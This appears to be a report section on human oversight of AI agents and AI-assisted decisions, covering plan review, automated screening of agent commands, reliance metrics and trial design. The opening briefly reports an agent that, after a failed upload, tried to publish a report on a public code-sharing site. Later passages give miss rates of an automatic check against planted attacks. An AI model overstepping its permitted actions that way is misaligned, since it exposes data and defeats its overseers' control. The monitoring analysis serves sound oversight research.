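A plan gives the operator fewer decisions, each covering more of the agent's work. It also shows what the commands are for, which a single approval prompt often does not. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read and evaluate plans.

Plans cannot cover everything that happens later. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A person who had reviewed the plan would have seen an ordinary upload, because the danger arose only when the agent improvised after the failure. Plan review could catch a bad approach before it wastes hours of work, but an agent that can change course also needs some check on its actions. None of the experiments described here tested how many people would notice a danger planted in a plan.

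### Automatic screening

Automated screening helps when few commands need blocking, because a program can examine every command without fatigue. In Anthropic's study, the block rate stayed the same as sessions went on.

In the earlier example, this could cut the operator's reading time from 83 hours to under two. Suppose that a check catches 89% of dangerous commands, as in the study, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, an illustrative figure. Of 10,000 commands, two of which are dangerous, it would flag about 202. About one in 113 of those would be dangerous, well above the one-in-1,200 threshold, so each would be worth reading. Only about one in 45,000 of the unflagged commands would be dangerous, so the developer could reasonably leave them unread.

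But more than 99% of the flagged commands would still be harmless, a higher false-alarm ratio than tornado warnings have. If the system passed them all to a person as identical prompts, warning fatigue could return. Anthropic's check reduces this problem by blocking a risky command and letting the agent look for a safer way to proceed, so the user sees fewer prompts.

Two other results from Anthropic favour screening, though neither is as direct as the experiment with testers. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen between the two, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research planted artificial attacks in records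 of coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the automatic check, the share of these attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Of the five remedies, screening has the strongest evidence that it stops dangerous commands, but nearly all of that evidence comes from the company that sells it. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to working systems. Such reviews would be rare, and operators would know in advance that they mattered. The prompts in the study were very different, so the 13.6% detection rate may badly underestimate how well people would do in these reviews.

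## How can one tell whether a display improves decisions?

The researchers who tested approval prompts could count people's mistakes because they knew which command was dangerous. Overseers' trust in a display, their liking for it and how often they follow the AI can all rise while their decisions get worse. An organisation may still be tempted to judge a display by these measures, because in ordinary work nobody knows straight away which outputs are wrong.

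### Trust, agreement and switching

More trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. Satisfaction is no more reliable a measure. In an image-labelling study by Zhang and colleagues, the display that helped participants most was not the one they valued most highly.

Many researchers measure behaviour instead. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review report how often people's final decisions matched the AI's, and eight report how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer. Both measures count agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right.

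Suppose two reviewers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see the AI's answers, and then give their final answers. Each reviewer starts with 70 right answers, and the AI has 80. Each disagrees with the AI on 30 questions, of which the AI is right on 20 and the reviewer on 10. Each reviewer switches to the AI's answer 15 times.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 85% | 85% |
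| Switched after disagreeing | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Switched when the AI was right | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 65% |

The reviewers differ only in the last three rows. Researchers call the measure in the third row relative AI reliance and the one in the fourth relative self-reliance. A trial needs to report both, because someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

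These measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments asked them to do. Many real reviewers see the AI's output immediately. In that case, a trial can measure their accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checkers.

Figures for "over-reliance" need careful interpretation because researchers define the term differently. One common definition includes anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing it. Another includes only people who switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

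### From accuracy to cost

Accuracy is a better measure than agreement, but it has two faults, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* illustrates with a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Suppose a patient's photograph shows signs that usually mean melanoma, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Accuracy counts the doctor's diagnosis of melanoma as a mistake, although it was the best judgment at the time. Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even if psoriasis had been more likely, the doctor might have been right to test for melanoma, because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a needless test.

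Adding up costs solves the second problem. Using expected costs, much as the original road-salting experiment used expected profit, also solves the first.

### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

A total cost is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could have been. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable that information is, and always chooses the option with the best expected result. The paper applies this method to choices between a person's own answer and the AI's, but it also works for choices between accepting an output and checking it.

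In an example with 100 outputs, 80 have a calibrated confidence score of 95% and 20 have a score of 60%. On average, four of the first group and eight of the second are wrong. As before, a check takes 5 minutes and always finds any error, and an uncaught error leads to 60 minutes of lost time.

| What the reviewer does | Checks | Uncaught errors | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 minutes | 720 minutes | 720 minutes |
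| Checks everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Checks only the 20 marked 60% | 100 | 240 | 340 |
| Checks half of each group | 250 | 360 | 610 |

Without the scores, the ideal reviewer checks everything, which takes 500 minutes. With them, the ideal reviewer checks only the 20 doubtful outputs, for an expected total of 340 minutes. The scores can therefore save up to 160 minutes. Reviewers who check half of each group have a total of 610 minutes, so they would do better to ignore the scores and check everything.

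These reviewers lose 270 minutes compared with the ideal. Someone who also made 50 checks but chose them perfectly would check all 20 doubtful outputs and 30 of the others. The checks would take 250 minutes and the remaining errors would add an expected 150, for a total of 400. Making too many checks therefore accounts for 60 of the 270 minutes (400 − 340), and checking the wrong outputs accounts for the other 210 (610 − 400).

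In general, let *R*₀ be the best expected payoff without the display's information, *R* the best with it, and *B* the payoff that people achieve. Let *Rₘ* be the best payoff available to someone who follows the AI as often as those people do. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the value of the information:

- loss from relying on the AI too much or too little: (*R* − *Rₘ*) / (*R* − *R*₀)
- loss from relying on it in the wrong cases: (*Rₘ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

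With costs counted as negative payoffs, the two losses in the example are 60/160 (about 0.4) and 210/160 (about 1.3). Guo and colleagues call the second discrimination loss, but it measures a failing of the people rather than of the scores.

Suppose that a different system gives 80 outputs a confidence score of 90% and the other 20 a score of 80%. These scores can also be calibrated, with 12 errors in total. But both are below the 91.7% confidence at which a check stops being worthwhile, so the ideal reviewer checks everything with or without them and gains nothing from the display. If reviewers check half of each group, the total is again 610 minutes, as with the first system. A trial that reported only this total would not show that the first system needs a clearer display or better instructions, while the second needs more informative scores.

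### What the method found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results for the law school admission questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They found that people relied on the AI somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it reduced their performance much more. People therefore needed help recognising the AI's mistakes, and general warnings to trust it less would have done little good.

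In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from combining their answers with the AI's. No display could therefore have produced much complementarity. Researchers could have discovered this from a small pilot, before testing several displays on hundreds of people.

The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only once, a program can memorise the right choice for each from its known outcome, so the estimate assumes knowledge that no one would have when deciding. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases. An organisation whose display has only a few confidence levels avoids most of this difficulty.

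Later work looks at what information people are already using. In Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, the extra value of a signal *V* to someone who already makes decisions *D* is

*R*(*D*, *V*) − *R*(*D*),

where *R* is the best expected payoff from the information in brackets. The value is small if the signal is uninformative or if the person's decisions already reflect it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise distinguishes the value of an AI's signal alone from its value together with the person's own information.

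The 2025 paper applies this measure to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions alone contained about 65% of the value of all the information the researchers could measure. People's decisions contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and about 30% with them, so people who saw the predictions left more than half of the AI's information unused.

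The researchers also tested whether the measure could identify a more helpful AI. They had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two models, which were about equally accurate. One model used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other, a difference too small to be convincing. When the display also highlighted where the model's estimate contained information that people tended to miss, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. The researchers built the advantage into the task, so the result shows that the idea can work but not how often it will.

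### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

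Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much the comparison matters. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. The AI helped people in both tasks, but only in the bird task was there complementarity, with people and the AI together doing better than either alone. Across all the experiments, people with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

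In an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to confidence and explanations, and more to how work is divided between people and AI. That goes further than the evidence allows, because the experiments that showed confidence also differed from those that did not in tasks, participants and AI systems. Gains from good confidence scores and losses from bad ones could also cancel out in the average.

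*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the analysis with newer, generative AI. For this update, AI agents searched for papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). These results do not show that combinations of people and AI are improving. The original analysis had given some reason to hope so, because it found no overall loss or gain in the 2022–23 experiments, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

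These results combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they do not measure how well people catch an AI's errors. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, perhaps because small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published in journals. Still, the two analyses agree closely despite sharing almost no experiments.

### Design choices that can change the result

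An experiment's comparison groups determine what it can show. In the 2026 analysis, 451 experiments compared people with and without AI, but only 54 of them also tested the AI alone. The others cannot show whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone. If the law requires a person to decide, the comparison with people alone may matter more. To evaluate a confidence score, researchers also need a group that sees the AI's answer without the score.

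A display that improves decisions when the AI is often wrong can worsen them when the AI is rarely wrong. Suppose a warning makes people 15 percentage points less likely to accept wrong answers and 3 points less likely to accept right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the warning prevents people from accepting 7.5 wrong answers and causes them to reject 1.5 right ones. If only five are wrong, it prevents them from accepting 0.75 wrong answers and causes them to reject 2.85 right ones. Many of the experiments described earlier used AI that was wrong about half the time, which makes their displays look more useful than they would be with a more accurate model.

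Feedback can change how readily people raise an alarm as well as how skilled they are. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read one set of images with immediate feedback and then read another set. On the second set, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 11.4% higher, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) was 18.5% lower. Some of the change may reflect differences between the two sets. Measuring only sensitivity would have made the result look like a clear success. A trial should give feedback only if reviewers will get it in their daily work.

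How study participants are paid affects how they weigh mistakes against effort. A flat fee gives them little reason to check anything, and a bonus for accuracy penalizes all mistakes equally. A bonus that shrinks more for more serious mistakes comes closer to an overseer's real incentives, if participants understand it.

Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. It is unclear which way this biases the results. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 update crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did. Neither analysis compared the groups on the same tasks.

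Most experiments also last a single session, so they can underestimate a display's benefit if people later learn to use it, or overestimate the benefit if people later stop paying attention to it. In Jain and colleagues' study, the benefit of showing evidence to fact-checkers disappeared with practice.

### Do gains survive in everyday use?

There seems to be no overall figure for how often gains from uncertainty displays persist outside experiments. The closest evidence comes from other decision aids, and it gives reason for caution.

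During a colonoscopy, an AI system can draw a frame on the doctor's screen around anything that looks like a growth. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* reviews 15 randomised trials of such systems. Ten found a significant increase in the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Two trials in more ordinary settings, both with experienced doctors, found no significant gain. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, which covered seven hospitals, doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the AI and 37.7% without it. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, the figures were 34.5% with the AI and 32.9% without it.

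With 497 and 914 patients, these trials could have missed a gain of several percentage points. The earlier trials also involved real patients, so the contrast is not simply between laboratory and clinic. But a hospital that expected the typical published gain could well have seen less improvement.

In court, a judge can agree with a tool more often without making better decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided which arrested people had to deposit money to be released before trial. In a random half of about 1,900 cases, the judge saw a recommendation from a tool that estimates the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of those cases and 69.9% of the others, but the share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.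 The tool's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judge's decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a wider review of such tools, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

### A minimal trial

An organisation can test a display on its own work by deciding at random, case by case, who sees it, as the court trial did.

1. Choose one decision and estimate the cost of a check, an uncaught error and a needless rejection. Make total cost per output the main measure before the trial starts.
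2. For each output from normal work, choose at random whether the reviewer sees the AI's answer alone or with the new display. If a missing score could mislead reviewers, assign the display by reviewer or by day instead.
3. Record what reviewers accept, reject and check, and how long they take.
4. Ask experts to judge a random sample of outputs, including accepted ones, without knowing which display the reviewer saw.
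5. Compare the two groups' costs with the cost of accepting everything, the cost of checking everything, and the lowest cost possible with the scores. Use one half of the outputs to find the best rule and the other half to measure its cost, so that the rule does not benefit from hindsight.
6. Repeat the comparison a few months later.

The necessary size of a trial depends on the likely gain. In the 100-output example, suppose that reviewers without the scores check half of the outputs at random, with an average loss of 6.1 minutes per output, and that perfect use of the scores would cut this to 3.4. A trial would need about 350 outputs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the full gain, and about 1,500 for the same chance of detecting a gain half that size. Differences between reviewers would raise these numbers, and rare errors could raise them much further. An organisation that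 cannot obtain so many expert judgments could plant known errors among the outputs, as the study of approval prompts did, but the planted errors would have to resemble real ones and be about as rare.

Another difficulty is that when operators reject a command, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the same problem with defendants whom the judge did not release unconditionally, and showed that random assignment largely solves it. Suppose that operators review 1,000 commands without a warning display and approve 900, of which 20 do harm. With the display, they review another 1,000 and approve 880, of which 8 do harm. They therefore approve 880 harmless commands without the display and 872 with it. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of harmless commands, so the display must have led operators to reject about 8 more of them. It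 prevented about 12 harmful commands and caused about 8 needless rejections, and the organisation can work this out without running any of the rejected commands.
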